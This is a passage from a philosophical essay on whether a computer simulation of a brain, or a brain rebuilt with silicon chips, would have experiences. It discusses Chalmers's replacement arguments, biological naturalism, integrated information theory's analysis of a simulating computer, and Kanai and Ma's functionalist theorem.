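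Chalmers says that the same reasoning applies to the single worker if the marks on paper keep the brain's causal organisation. He could stipulate that the chips kept it, but whether the marks do is open to dispute. Neuron A's chip acted directly on neuron B's chip, whereas the worker reads A's record, follows some rules and changes B's record. Chalmers counts this as one record affecting another, with the worker's help. Someone who thinks that the worker is doing all the causing can agree that Robot is conscious and still deny that the simulated person is. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties experience to the causal structure of the physical hardware, can make a similar distinction.

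Doubling up also makes the system very slow. The dancing argument doesn't apply directly, because nobody could switch a working brain over to a circuit that took a week to answer. Chalmers suggests slowing down the rest of the system to match, and thinks it would be arbitrary if a change of speed altered qualia when nothing else could. Matching the speeds is easy in a full simulation, because the simulated world can slow down along with the brain.

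### Can a chip do a neuron's job?

Peter Godfrey-Smith objects to a much earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a surgeon could replace the neurons without changing how the patient behaves. He suspects that electrical oscillations matter to experience, but his doubts go beyond them. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) summarises his 2016 argument that neural activity also depends on metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing, so that replacing living parts with silicon would inevitably change how the brain worked and what the patient did. Joe might then say that the colours were fading, in which case there would be nothing strange about him.

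In his commentary on *Reality+*, Godfrey-Smith asks how accurate the timing would have to be in a perfect copy, for instance when two neurons fire together. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a trillionth of a millisecond) later than it did, and the person would still have behaved sensibly. A substitute therefore needs to match the timing only as closely as the noise allows, though it might have to reproduce the noise too.

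Godfrey-Smith says that this misses his point, because he never claimed that simulated people would have to be perfect copies of anyone. He was criticising Chalmers for using perfect copies as a premise, as when Chalmers writes that "a perfect simulation of my brain and body will behave exactly like me". Godfrey-Smith thinks that without that premise, one of the main reasons for believing that experience doesn't depend on biology is gone.

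Chalmers's fading argument allows for imperfect chips, as long as the patient keeps behaving like a human being and doesn't report that his experiences are fading. But the appeal to noise justifies ignoring only differences that are too small for the brain to depend on. If electric fields help coordinate thousands of neurons, a chip that doesn't respond to those fields or contribute to them will make a systematic difference, which will grow as the surgeon adds more chips.

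Seth reports another example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons signal to one another partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes. A chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places, which Seth calls infeasible. Cao argues more generally that evolution has closely tied mental functions to the chemistry that carries them out, and that this probably rules out materials like silicon.

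Chalmers has a fallback for objections of this kind. If silicon can't do what neurons do, then no silicon system has the brain's organisation, and his principle doesn't apply to silicon. He can still hold that anything with the same organisation would have the same experiences. But this reply gives up the silicon example, and a principle that applies only to brains wouldn't show that a simulated person has the same experiences as a physical one.

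In a simulation, the difficulty is the amount of computation required. The computer has to work out where nitric oxide and electric fields would spread, but it doesn't have to detect any real gas or field. Seth suspects that even a simulation would have too many locations to track. With enough computing power, though, the simulated person would behave as a physical person does, and Godfrey-Smith would have to rely on his other claim, that computing an oscillation is not the same as having one.

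Chalmers suspects that surgeons will be able to replace neurons with chips, perhaps within decades, and that the results will help settle the argument. If patients reported that their experiences were fading, that would support Godfrey-Smith. If they reported no change, he would be wrong about their behaviour, but their reports could still be false.

### Whether to believe the patient

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using such reports to test whether silicon can support experience. In her Chip Test, surgeons replace a person's brain with chips one small part at a time, and the person checks after each step whether any experience has gone missing. The chips pass if the person notices no loss by the end.

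Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test can't convince the people it is for. Let $r_0$ be the person before surgery and $r_n$ the person after all $n$ replacements. Anyone who needs the test must doubt $r_n$'s word, because otherwise they could just ask $r_n$. But $r_{n-1}$ is almost identical to $r_n$, and $r_{n-2}$ to $r_{n-1}$, so the doubter has no obvious reason to start trusting the reports at any particular point on the way back to $r_0$.

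They illustrate this with a simplified brain in which one module handles introspection by sending queries to other regions. Suppose activity in region B normally produces the feeling of thirst, and surgeons replace region B with a chip. The chip sends out the same signals as the living tissue, including the reply to the introspection module. So the person will sincerely say that they still feel thirsty, even if the feeling has gone and nobody designed the chip to deceive them.

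Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, uses the same reasoning against Chalmers. He argues that Joe's error would not be mysterious, because his introspection would receive the same signals as when he saw bright red. For dancing qualia, Schwitzgebel compares the switch to a device that makes the light from a red tree look exactly like the light from a green one, so that even someone with excellent eyesight would call the tree green.

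Chalmers has a reason to treat Joe differently from Robot. If Robot has no experience, "there is nobody in there to be wrong", whereas Joe is conscious and mistaken. Chalmers therefore relies on the general rule that conscious, rational people aren't this wrong about their own experience, not on Joe's testimony. But all the evidence for that rule comes from people with living brains. Schwitzgebel's example explains why the rule might fail in someone whose brain is partly silicon, and anyone who already thinks that Robot might be unconscious has no reason to expect it to hold in that case.

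Block has made a similar criticism, according to Mogensen. Chalmers says Joe has no malfunction, because his brain has the same organisation as a healthy one. But if Joe's introspective beliefs are all false, it is natural to call that a malfunction. Chalmers can deny this only by assuming that only organisation determines whether a mind is working properly.

Chalmers offers the argument to compare the implausible consequences of different views, and it still works for that purpose. If the organisation could stay the same while experience disappeared, at some point a thoughtful person could be completely mistaken about what they were feeling, and nothing they or anyone else noticed would reveal it. Some people will find that too implausible to accept. Schwitzgebel doesn't, though he agrees with Chalmers's conclusion for other reasons.

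Mogensen offers a way to deny that Robot is conscious without saying that Joe is mistaken. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As the surgeon adds chips, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether there is still a bronze statue on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze statue of somebody else. Likewise, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a duller one, so he isn't seeing weak pink and calling it red.

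This solution depends on two debatable assumptions. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that someone is having an experience. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to accept, although it is also hard to believe that evolution produced the first conscious animal in a single step. The second is that experience depends on the brain as a whole. Otherwise the surgeon could replace only the neurons that handle vision, and Joe would still hear the crowd but be blind without knowing it. If Mogensen is right about both, fading and sudden disappearance aren't the only possibilities, and the *reductio* fails.

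### Seth's biological naturalism

Mogensen shows how someone who thinks that experience requires living tissue could resist the argument, but he doesn't claim that this view is true. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it probably is. He defends *biological naturalism*, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't insist that life has to be based on carbon.

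*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that Seth can reject conscious digital computers even if biological naturalism is false. The claim that computation alone doesn't produce consciousness is very likely enough. The same applies to a simulated person, whose experiences would have to come from computation alone.

Seth argues, in part, that brains don't separate software from hardware as computers do. Engineers design computers so that a program does the same thing on any suitable machine. In a brain, some nerve impulses seem to protect the cell from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so the same impulse may both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive. There may be no level at which a brain's program can be separated from the machinery that runs it.

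Researchers have begun to develop measures that could test this. These measures assess whether a system's small-scale details help to predict its large-scale behaviour once its large-scale state is known. In a computer that works properly, the details don't help. If the details inside a brain's neurons don't help either, once the state of the whole neurons is known, a simulation could safely ignore them. If they do help, the simulation would have to include finer detail, and the claim that a brain has a single program to copy would look weaker.

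Seth's argument for his own view starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Many of these predictions concern the body's condition, such as its blood pressure, and serve to keep it within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions, and perhaps a basic feeling of being alive, come from this regulation. He traces the process down to single cells, which must keep rebuilding themselves to survive, and concludes that experience is tied to living matter at every level.

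A simulated woman's brain would make the same predictions about her computed heart, and those predictions would likewise keep it beating. She would lack only real self-maintenance. Whether Seth's argument applies to her therefore depends on its last step, from the claim that our experiences have to do with staying alive to the claim that only living things can have them. The predictions could explain why experience feels as it does even if experience doesn't require living cells.

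Even sympathetic researchers who commented on Seth's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* had doubts. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of biological naturalism but thinks that basing it on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, in which case a machine could have them without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and very simple systems with unexpected abilities, to argue that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. Seth himself says that his arguments make silicon minds less plausible but don't rule them out.

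Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, asks what biological naturalists think a computer would be missing. If they think it could never do what a conscious animal does, they need to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that computers can't have it. Most of the leading candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states, seem possible for a computer. If they think a computer could do everything a conscious animal does and still feel nothing, their view implies that consciousness makes no difference to how anyone learns, talks or plans. Schwitzgebel allows that this could be true but thinks it needs an argument.

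A complete simulation of a person leaves biological naturalists with the second option, because the simulated person would have all of a human being's abilities by design. Block has recently explored a view of this kind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes his "meat hypothesis" as the idea that consciousness may depend not only on the brain's computations but also on the biological mechanisms that carry them out. On this view, the chips in Joe's head would perform the same computations as his neurons but lack the mechanisms needed for consciousness. This describes what Robot might be missing, but it doesn't yet give us a reason to think that Robot is missing anything.

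Schwitzgebel has his own reason for doubting that the material matters. He and Jeremy Pober argue that intelligent life has probably evolved many times in the observable universe, out of many different materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only creatures made like us were conscious. This counts against the view that experience requires human biochemistry. But these aliens would all be alive, so Seth could accept that they are all conscious and still deny that a person whose metabolism is only computed is conscious.

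## A brain program on an ordinary computer

Chalmers's argument extends to a simulated woman only if the computer running her brain program has the brain's causal organisation. But the same computer could run a spreadsheet, and it has far fewer processors than a brain has neurons. It might only be calculating what something with the brain's organisation would do, without having that organisation itself.

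### Could a stone run a brain program?

Anyone who ties experience to running a program has to say what it takes for an object to run one. We might require only that someone can match the object's states to the program's states in the right order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything meets this requirement.

A traffic-light program goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states, $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on, and never repeats one. We can match $p_1$ to red, $p_2$ to green, $p_3$ to amber, $p_4$ to red again, and continue the pattern. Green then follows red every time, as the program requires, so the stone is running the program. The same method works for a program that describes an hour of someone's brain activity. Searle made a similar argument about his wall, which he thought he could interpret as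 running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that there is no objective fact about which program an object runs.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's matching covers only what actually happens to the stone. To run the program, the stone would have to go on to a green state *whenever* it was in a red one. But if a cloud had covered the sun after $p_1$, the stone would have cooled and never reached $p_2$.

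This reply doesn't completely solve the problem, because Chalmers admits that someone can modify Putnam's argument to get around it if a program takes no input. He blames the fact that such programs give each state of the whole system a single label, without describing its parts. His definition therefore represents a brain's state as a list, with one item for each part. He calls a program with a rule for how each item changes a *combinatorial-state automaton*. An object runs it only if each item corresponds to its own part of the object, most naturally a separate physical region.

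Very few objects meet this standard. Suppose the list has 1,000 items with 10 possible values each. There are then $10^{1000}$ possible states, and the rules assign each of them one successor out of $10^{1000}$. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would get every one of these right is about

$$\left(\frac{1}{10^{1000}}\right)^{10^{1000}}$$

and a brain has far more than 1,000 parts. The estimate isn't a proof, because someone who wanted to find a match could try many different ways of dividing up the stone. Chalmers also admits that he can't rule out surprises in physics, such as protons with an infinitely rich internal structure. But he puts the burden on anyone who thinks that his definition lets a stone run a brain program.

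An object can still run several programs at once. The computer on Chalmers's desk was running a text editor and a clock, and he says there is no such thing as "the" program that a physical object runs. So he partly agrees with Searle's complaint that a brain runs any number of programs. The important point for him is that each claim about what an object runs is objectively true or false.

A stone doesn't run a brain program, but a computer that simulates a brain has a much better claim to be running one. It gives the right results for any input, and its memory holds a value for every neuron. Chalmers says such a computer will share the brain's causal topology "if appropriately designed", which leaves open whether an ordinary computer meets that condition.

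### Beisbart's two mappings

Bostrom assumes that a computer running a sufficiently detailed brain simulation would have experiences. In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) divides this assumption into substrate independence and the claim that a computer has the structure experience requires if it simulates a brain very realistically. Beisbart accepts substrate independence for the sake of argument and disputes the claim about computers.

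He discusses only general-purpose computers. Engineers might build special hardware with components connected the way neurons are, and he allows that substrate independence might apply to that. But a simulated person also needs surroundings, which will have to run on a general-purpose computer, so it makes sense to run the brain there too. He asks whether a computer would be conscious *because* it simulates a brain, and sets aside the possibility that computers are conscious just because they do difficult calculations.

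According to Beisbart, a simulation can model a brain in four ways. It solves equations about a brain, it describes an imaginary brain that fits those equations, and it may show pictures of one on a screen. The computer is also a physical model of a brain, because its states correspond to a brain's states. Only this correspondence could give the hardware a brain's structure.

He constructs the correspondence in two steps. Suppose that after each simulated millisecond the computer prints a line of numbers that gives the state of every neuron in the model. Just before each line appears, the hardware is in some state $c$ that causes the printing. One mapping, $\varphi$, takes $c$ to the state of the model that the line describes. Another, $\psi$, takes that state of the model to a class of brain states. It has to be a class because the model leaves out details, so many slightly different brain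 states fit it. If the simulation is accurate, the combined mapping keeps everything in order:

$$c_1 \text{ then } c_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \psi(\varphi(c_1)) \text{ then } \psi(\varphi(c_2))$$

To use the simulation to predict what a brain will do next, scientists need the state of the whole computer to match the state of the whole brain at each moment. Beisbart calls this analogy "extremely thin" because the way the computer's parts interact doesn't match the way the brain's parts interact.

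One reason is that computers move data around. Suppose a single neuron's voltage had been slightly higher and the rest of the brain had been the same. If the computer were organised like the brain, one of its parts would differ slightly. But the computer may store the neuron's value in different places at different times, and many different hardware states can produce the same printout. So the hardware states that correspond to the two brain states could differ throughout the memory.

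Another reason would apply even if every value stayed in one place. Physicists simulate large numbers of particles that attract one another. A real particle's position depends on where all the particles were a moment earlier and on the forces they exerted. The computer may calculate the number for that position by addition, so the number's immediate causes are the contents of a couple of registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. Its earlier causes include the hardware that stores the program, which corresponds to nothing among the particles. Similarly, other neurons make a neuron in a brain fire, but a stored instruction would also help to cause the change in a simulated neuron.

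Beisbart concludes that a brain and a computer simulating it do not run the same combinatorial-state automaton, at least if we divide both into natural parts. So Chalmers's own test would count against the simulated woman.

The point about storage seems less important. A programmer could give every neuron a permanent address, and it would be odd if the woman's pain depended on whether the operating system had rearranged its memory. The point about causes is harder to answer. Chalmers can say that his definition requires only that each neuron's value depend in the right way on the values one step earlier, not that the immediate causes match. Neurons in a brain also affect one another indirectly, through a long series of chemical events. But the stored program takes part in every interaction. A living neuron has its own machinery for responding to signals, whereas billions of simulated neurons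 may share a single set of instructions. Chalmers would probably treat the instructions like the man in the Chinese room, as something that helps the neurons' values affect one another. His definition permits this, but it doesn't explain why sharing the machinery should make no difference to experience.

### The computer that simulates a galaxy

Beisbart also presents a dilemma. Only some brain states come with experience. Let $C$ be the set of all hardware states that correspond to those brain states. Does the computer have to be in a state in $C$ to be conscious?

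If it does, its experience depends on a very artificial property. The states in $C$ share no simple property of their voltages or circuits. Beisbart compares $C$ to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue, because we don't base predictions on such artificial properties.

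If the computer doesn't have to be in $C$, then only its natural properties matter. A computer simulating a galaxy has the same kinds of natural properties as one simulating a brain, since the circuits in both add, compare and store. So if one of them is conscious, the other should be too, and simulating a brain makes no difference.

A functionalist should say that the computer does have to be in $C$, and deny that $C$ is like grue. Someone could use a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a program while it runs, to find the value for a single neuron, raise it above the firing threshold, and correctly predict which other neurons will respond. Grue doesn't support predictions like that. This suggests that "neuron 5 is firing" describes something real about the computer, even though describing the same thing in terms of voltages would take an enormously long list.

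Beisbart considers a different reply, that the computer resembles a brain in several ways, because it also computes and because some of its components behave a bit like neurons. He answers that several loose analogies don't necessarily add up to a close one. He is right, but functionalists claim a single close match, at the level of the simulated neurons. If there is one, we still need to know whether experience depends on that level or on the computer's circuits.

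### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, experience depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system. Unlike the biological view, the theory doesn't require living tissue, but its supporters have calculated that an ordinary computer has the wrong kind of causes and effects. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the latest version in mathematical detail.

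The theory starts from experience, not from the brain. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five features that they think every experience has: it exists for its subject, it is one particular experience, it is unified, it has definite limits, and it has a structure. The theory requires a matching physical feature for each. A conscious system must affect itself, in a specific way and as a whole. It must consist of a definite set of units, and groups of those units must affect one another in a structured way.

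Two pairs of units, each unit either on or off, illustrate unity. In the first pair, each unit copies the other's last state, so replacing the signals between them with random noise changes what both units do. In the second pair, each unit copies only its *own* last state. Cutting these units off from each other changes nothing, so they are two separate systems. The theory measures unity with a quantity called $\varphi_s$, which depends on how much difference it makes to divide the system at its weakest point. For the second pair, $\varphi_s = 0$. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains, this means that only systems with feedback loops can be conscious.

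The set of units with the highest $\varphi_s$ is called a complex. One then sets that complex aside, finds the set with the next highest $\varphi_s$ among the remaining units, and continues until the system is divided into complexes that don't overlap. Each complex has a "cause-effect structure", which describes how all its groups of units affect one another. According to the theory, every quality of an experience, such as how red looks or how an acute pain feels, corresponds to something in this structure. Another quantity, $\Phi$, measures how much consciousness there is.

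Marshall and colleagues say the theory explains why the cerebellum isn't essential for experience, even though it has more neurons than the cortex. Its circuits work largely as separate modules. They say the theory also explains why patients may lose consciousness in some seizures, when neurons are highly active and closely linked but all do the same thing. The theory also inspired a clinical test in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The test reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people, including those under anaesthesia or with brain injuries.

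These findings suggest that integration has something to do with human consciousness, but they are much weaker evidence about computers. In a living brain, the physical integration of the neurons and the computation they carry out change together, so a functionalist could explain the same findings by saying that anaesthesia and seizures disrupt the computation. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a system that performs the computation without the integration.

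### Four units and a computer that simulates them

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple computer, designed on paper, that simulates a smaller system. The target system has four units, P, Q, R and S, each of which is on or off, while the computer has 117 units. Four of the computer's registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and others hold the target's rules as a program. A switching circuit uses the current state and the rules to work out the next state, which waits in a buffer until a clock allows the registers to change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

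The researchers then applied the theory to both systems. Marshall and colleagues summarise the results.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| Is it integrated as a whole? | Yes | No, $\varphi_s = 0$ |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Amount of consciousness, $\Phi$ | High for its size | 6 or less in each complex |
| What happens with a different target? | The cause-effect structure changes substantially | The structures stay simple and much the same |

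For the last comparison, the researchers replaced the target with four units that follow Rule 110, which sets each unit's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They also examined the computer at coarser scales, treating groups of units such as logic gates or registers as single units. The computer still didn't reproduce the target's structure, partly because everything in it has to pass through a few central components, which makes the system easy to divide.

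According to the theory, then, the computer and the target do the same thing but don't have the same experience. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences. If they are right, no single subject feels the ball hit the simulated woman's arm, because the computer contains only a lot of small complexes, none of which includes everything that goes into her pain. Since $\Phi$ is supposed to measure consciousness, each complex might have a faint experience of its own, but the machine would contain much the same faint experiences if it were simulating a galaxy. In terms of Beisbart's dilemma, the theory implies that only the hardware's natural properties matter, so simulating a brain is nothing special.

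Nobody has done this calculation for a brain or for a real computer. Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that researchers usually work with three to six units because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of units. There are 7 ways to divide four units into two groups, but about $8 \times 10^{34}$ ways to divide 117. Marshall and colleagues could analyse their computer only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. They argue that the same design could be extended to simulate a system of any size without becoming any more integrated. That is plausible for this design, but a modern machine with thousands of processors working in parallel is organised rather differently.

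They also limit their conclusion to conventional computers. A *neuromorphic* computer, which they propose to study next, has many simple components that work in parallel and signal to one another like neurons. It has no such bottlenecks and might be highly integrated. So on this theory, if two machines ran the same simulation of a woman, she might feel pain on one but not on the other.

### Same states, different parts

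This directly challenges the claim that running the right program is enough for experience, but it isn't always clear which functionalists it affects. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) shows three networks of three units each, all of which work as counters. An input of 1 moves the network to the next of its eight states, and an input of 0 leaves it where it is. The three networks give the same outputs and step through the same cycle, but their units are wired differently, so the theory assigns them different structures.

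Chalmers could agree that these networks differ in a way that matters. Their states correspond only as wholes, and he introduced combinatorial-state automata because that kind of match is too weak. The 117-unit computer is a much harder case for him, because it has a separate register for each of the target's units. If we look only at every eighth update, each register changes exactly as the corresponding unit does, and would do so from any starting state. So the computer seems to meet Chalmers's definition of running the target's program, including the requirement that the parts correspond, yet according to the theory its experience is nothing like the target's. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports that Chalmers has publicly asked supporters of the theory to explain why computers designed this way can't be conscious.

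The calculation shows what the theory implies, but not that it is true. Some people will think the result counts against the theory. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, used variations on the neuron-replacement case to criticise the theory's supporters for denying consciousness to conventional computers. If the theory is right, a patient could go on praising the bright red uniforms while a reorganisation of the hardware in his head broke up his experience, which is what Chalmers finds so implausible about Joe. But Shanahan neither rejects the theory outright nor defends functionalism.

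Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a related objection in 2019, known as the unfolding argument. In principle, a network with feedback loops could be replaced by a much larger one that has none but gives the same responses. According to the theory, the original might be conscious but the replacement isn't. Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support this claim about feedback, because scientists rely on what subjects say and do, and that would be the same in both cases. Albantakis answers that they overlook a source of evidence, because healthy adults know from their own experience that their reports are accurate, while the replacement network would have no experience to check its reports against. This is a reasonable defence of testing the theory on people, but it doesn't help with the simulated woman, because she would say that her arm hurts whether or not the theory is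 right about her.

### Kanai and Ma's four relations

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) defend a form of functionalism meant to answer these objections. They agree with integrated information theory that experience must depend on something in the system itself, not on how anyone describes it, and that the right inputs and outputs aren't enough. But they think this still leaves room for a conscious simulation, because people confuse four different relations a computer might have to a brain.

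A computer *simulates* a brain if an observer interprets the computer's states as standing for the brain's states. This interpretation depends on the observer's conventions. A weather model simulates a storm in the same sense. A computer *implements* a computation if its physical states reliably follow the computation's states, much as in Chalmers's definition.

*Intrinsic realisation* also requires that the states belong to the computer itself. A code can group a system's physical states so that they follow a computation, but if those groups make no difference to how the system behaves when disturbed, they belong to the code and not to the system. One system *duplicates* another if it also has the same relevant physical make-up, as an artificially grown brain might. Kanai and Ma argue that simulation isn't enough for consciousness, duplication isn't necessary, and intrinsic realisation is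 what matters.

They give five conditions for a way of grouping physical states to count as the system's own:

1. Physical causes inside the system carry it from one group of states to the next.
2. Interfering with the system changes what it does next in a lawful way.
3. Renaming the system's variables makes no difference.
4. What makes some states a group is what they do, not what someone takes them to mean.
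5. The current group, the input and any interference together determine the next group.

These conditions exclude the warming stone. Its "red" and "green" states are just temperatures that somebody has labelled, and cooling the stone doesn't turn green back into red in any lawful way.

A computer $M$ then has the same organisation as a brain $B$ if there is a suitable translation between them. Let $h$ translate the brain's states into the computer's, and let $k$ translate ways of interfering with the brain into ways of interfering with the computer. If the brain is in state $s$ and someone interferes with it in way $a$, call its next state $\Delta_B(s, a)$. Leaving out ordinary inputs, which need a translation of their own, the main requirement is that

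$$h(\Delta_B(s, a)) = \Delta_M(h(s), k(a))$$

Suppose a doctor numbs a nerve in a physical woman's arm, and a programmer makes the corresponding change to her simulated twin. What happens next in the two must correspond. This must hold for changes to internal parts as well as for events at the senses, and for anything an investigator could measure inside the two systems. If the body or its surroundings also matter to experience, the simulation must include them. These requirements exclude a film of a brain, and Kanai and Ma use a toy machine with two variables to show that they can also exclude a table of stored answers.

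### A theorem that does very little

Kanai and Ma then prove a theorem. Let $K(P)$ be the causal organisation of a system $P$, and let $Q(P)$ be some fact about its experience, such as whether it is in pain. Suppose that this fact depends only on the organisation, so that $Q(P) = F(K(P))$ for some rule $F$ that gives the same answer for matching organisations. If the computer and the brain have matching organisations, it follows that

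$$Q(M) = F(K(M)) = F(K(B)) = Q(B)$$

So if the physical woman is in pain, the simulated one is too. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and that they designed the argument that way. The two hard questions are whether experience depends only on causal organisation, as they assume, and whether a given computer has the right organisation. They don't claim to have answered either, or to have explained why any physical process comes with experience.

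They think the theorem is still useful because critics have to answer it, like Reichert's essay on rainstorms, by naming something that experience depends on and that the simulation lacks. But while Seth has to explain why experience depends on a living metabolism, functionalists also have to explain why it depends only on organisation.

Real simulations are never exact, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. It assumes that experience changes smoothly as organisation changes. More precisely, for some number $L$, a difference of size $\varepsilon$ in organisation never produces a difference of more than $L\varepsilon$ in experience. A good enough simulation of the woman would then feel almost exactly what she feels. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. If experience disappeared suddenly at some threshold, a tiny error near it could leave the simulation with no experience at all.

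Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer meets their conditions, and call this a substantive question. Someone using a debugger can change the value for one simulated neuron, with the same effects as stimulating the corresponding neuron in a brain, which supports the view that the computer does meet them. But someone could also change one of the computer's stored instructions, which would alter the behaviour of billions of simulated neurons at once. No single change to a brain corresponds to that, and Kanai and Ma require the possible interferences with the two systems to match one to one. This is a more exact version of Beisbart's worry about the stored program. The computer therefore passes only if changing its instructions doesn't count as an "admissible" interference. Kanai and Ma say that the system's own physical organisation should settle what is admissible, but they don't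 explain how.

### Which level counts

Kanai and Ma call the objection from integrated information theory the strongest of its kind, but they disagree with the theory on two points.

The theory's supporters classified the machine as a digital computer and treated its hardware elements as the units. Kanai and Ma argue that this divides the machine up as an outsider would, and that supporters should instead look for whatever units best capture the machine's own behaviour. A unit could be a combination of many pieces of hardware, such as a weighted sum of several hardware variables.

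The work on the 117-unit computer partly addresses this, because the researchers also tried larger units. They required each larger unit to be integrated itself, because nothing with real unity could, in their view, consist of parts that lack it. Marshall and colleagues report that the larger units that met this requirement didn't correspond to what the computer was simulating. This doesn't rule out the more unusual combinations that Kanai and Ma have in mind. The result also depends heavily on the requirement, since the value for a simulated neuron in an ordinary computer may do everything a neuron does in the simulation without being integrated in this sense.

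Kanai and Ma also question the theory's *exclusion postulate*, which says that a system is conscious only at the scale where it is most integrated. If the circuits are more integrated than the simulated neurons, then the circuits have whatever experience there is, and the simulated woman has none. Kanai and Ma neither accept the postulate nor claim that it is false. Without it, a computer could have her pain at the level of the simulated neurons, whether or not there was also experience at the level of the circuits. But dropping the postulate wouldn't be enough to change the theory's conclusion, because the computer in the study also failed to reproduce its target's structure at larger scales, so they need different units as well.

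Exclusion also addresses the problem of overlapping subjects. If many levels and groupings can be conscious at once, a living brain might contain a huge number of these subjects, including one for the whole cortex and another for the cortex minus a single neuron. Albantakis raises this problem for a rival theory, on which experience consists in broadcasting information around the brain, because that theory has no rule for deciding between overlapping systems. Kanai and Ma don't have a rule either. They say their framework could adopt one, but they leave open what it should be. Until they choose one, their theorem shows what follows if the simulated woman's brain has the right organisation at the right level, but not which level that is.

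## A simulation replayed, looked up or worked by hand

Suppose the computer does have the right organisation at the right level, and the ball really hurt the simulated woman. The computer logged every value in her brain at every step. A technician who wants to see the accident again can restore the starting state and let the program recalculate everything, or he can copy the logged values into memory one step at a time, as a projector shows the frames of a film. Either way, the same values appear in the same places in memory in the same order.

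If running the right program is enough for pain, then running it again hurts the simulated person again. Playing back a log of the run is different, because the values no longer depend on one another. When the program runs, a simulated neuron fires because of what other neurons did a moment earlier, whereas during playback it fires because the log contains a 1. Switching that neuron off halfway through playback would not change the next step, which is also read from the log.

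The philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagined something similar with a living brain. Scientists separate its neurons and give each one a cartridge that stimulates it whenever the other neurons would have. Then they scatter the neurons across the universe. Every neuron still fires when it would have in the intact brain, so if the pattern of firing determines experience, the scattered brain should still have its experiences. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, points out that someone who thinks computation determines experience can reject this conclusion, because a program also specifies what would happen if things were different. In an intact brain, neuron B might not have fired if neuron A hadn't, but in the scattered brain B would have fired anyway.

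### A machine with two bits

Kanai and Ma use their toy machine to compare several ways of producing the same output. The machine stores two bits, $x$ and $y$, and receives one input bit, $u$, at each step. Its output is $x$, and its rules are

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = x \oplus u$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the next values and $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the machine runs like this:

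| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $u$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| $x$ (the output) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At least four devices could produce the output 001011. The *recurrent machine* has one register for $x$ and one for $y$, and overwrites both at every step. The *unfolded circuit* has a separate component for each bit at each step, twelve in all, and uses each once. The *lookup table* lists the output for every possible series of inputs, which takes 63 entries for series of up to five bits. The *trace player* stores only the digits 001011 and displays them in order.

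The devices come apart when someone changes an input or interferes with $y$:

| Change | Recurrent machine | Unfolded circuit | Lookup table | Trace player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 001011 | 001011 | 001011 | 001011 |
| First input is 0, not 1 | 000001 | 000001 | 000001 | 001011 |
| Set $y$ to 1 once, at step 2 | 001110 | 001110 | No $y$ to set | No $y$ to set |
| Hold $y$ at 1 from step 2 on | 001111 | 001110 if only one component is held | No $y$ to hold | No $y$ to hold |

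The trace player corresponds to the technician's playback, and it fails as soon as the input changes. The lookup table gives the right output for any input, but no part of it does the job of $y$. Kanai and Ma accept that a table could pass if some part of it really behaved like $y$, but they say it would then be a mechanism of the right kind rather than a mere table.

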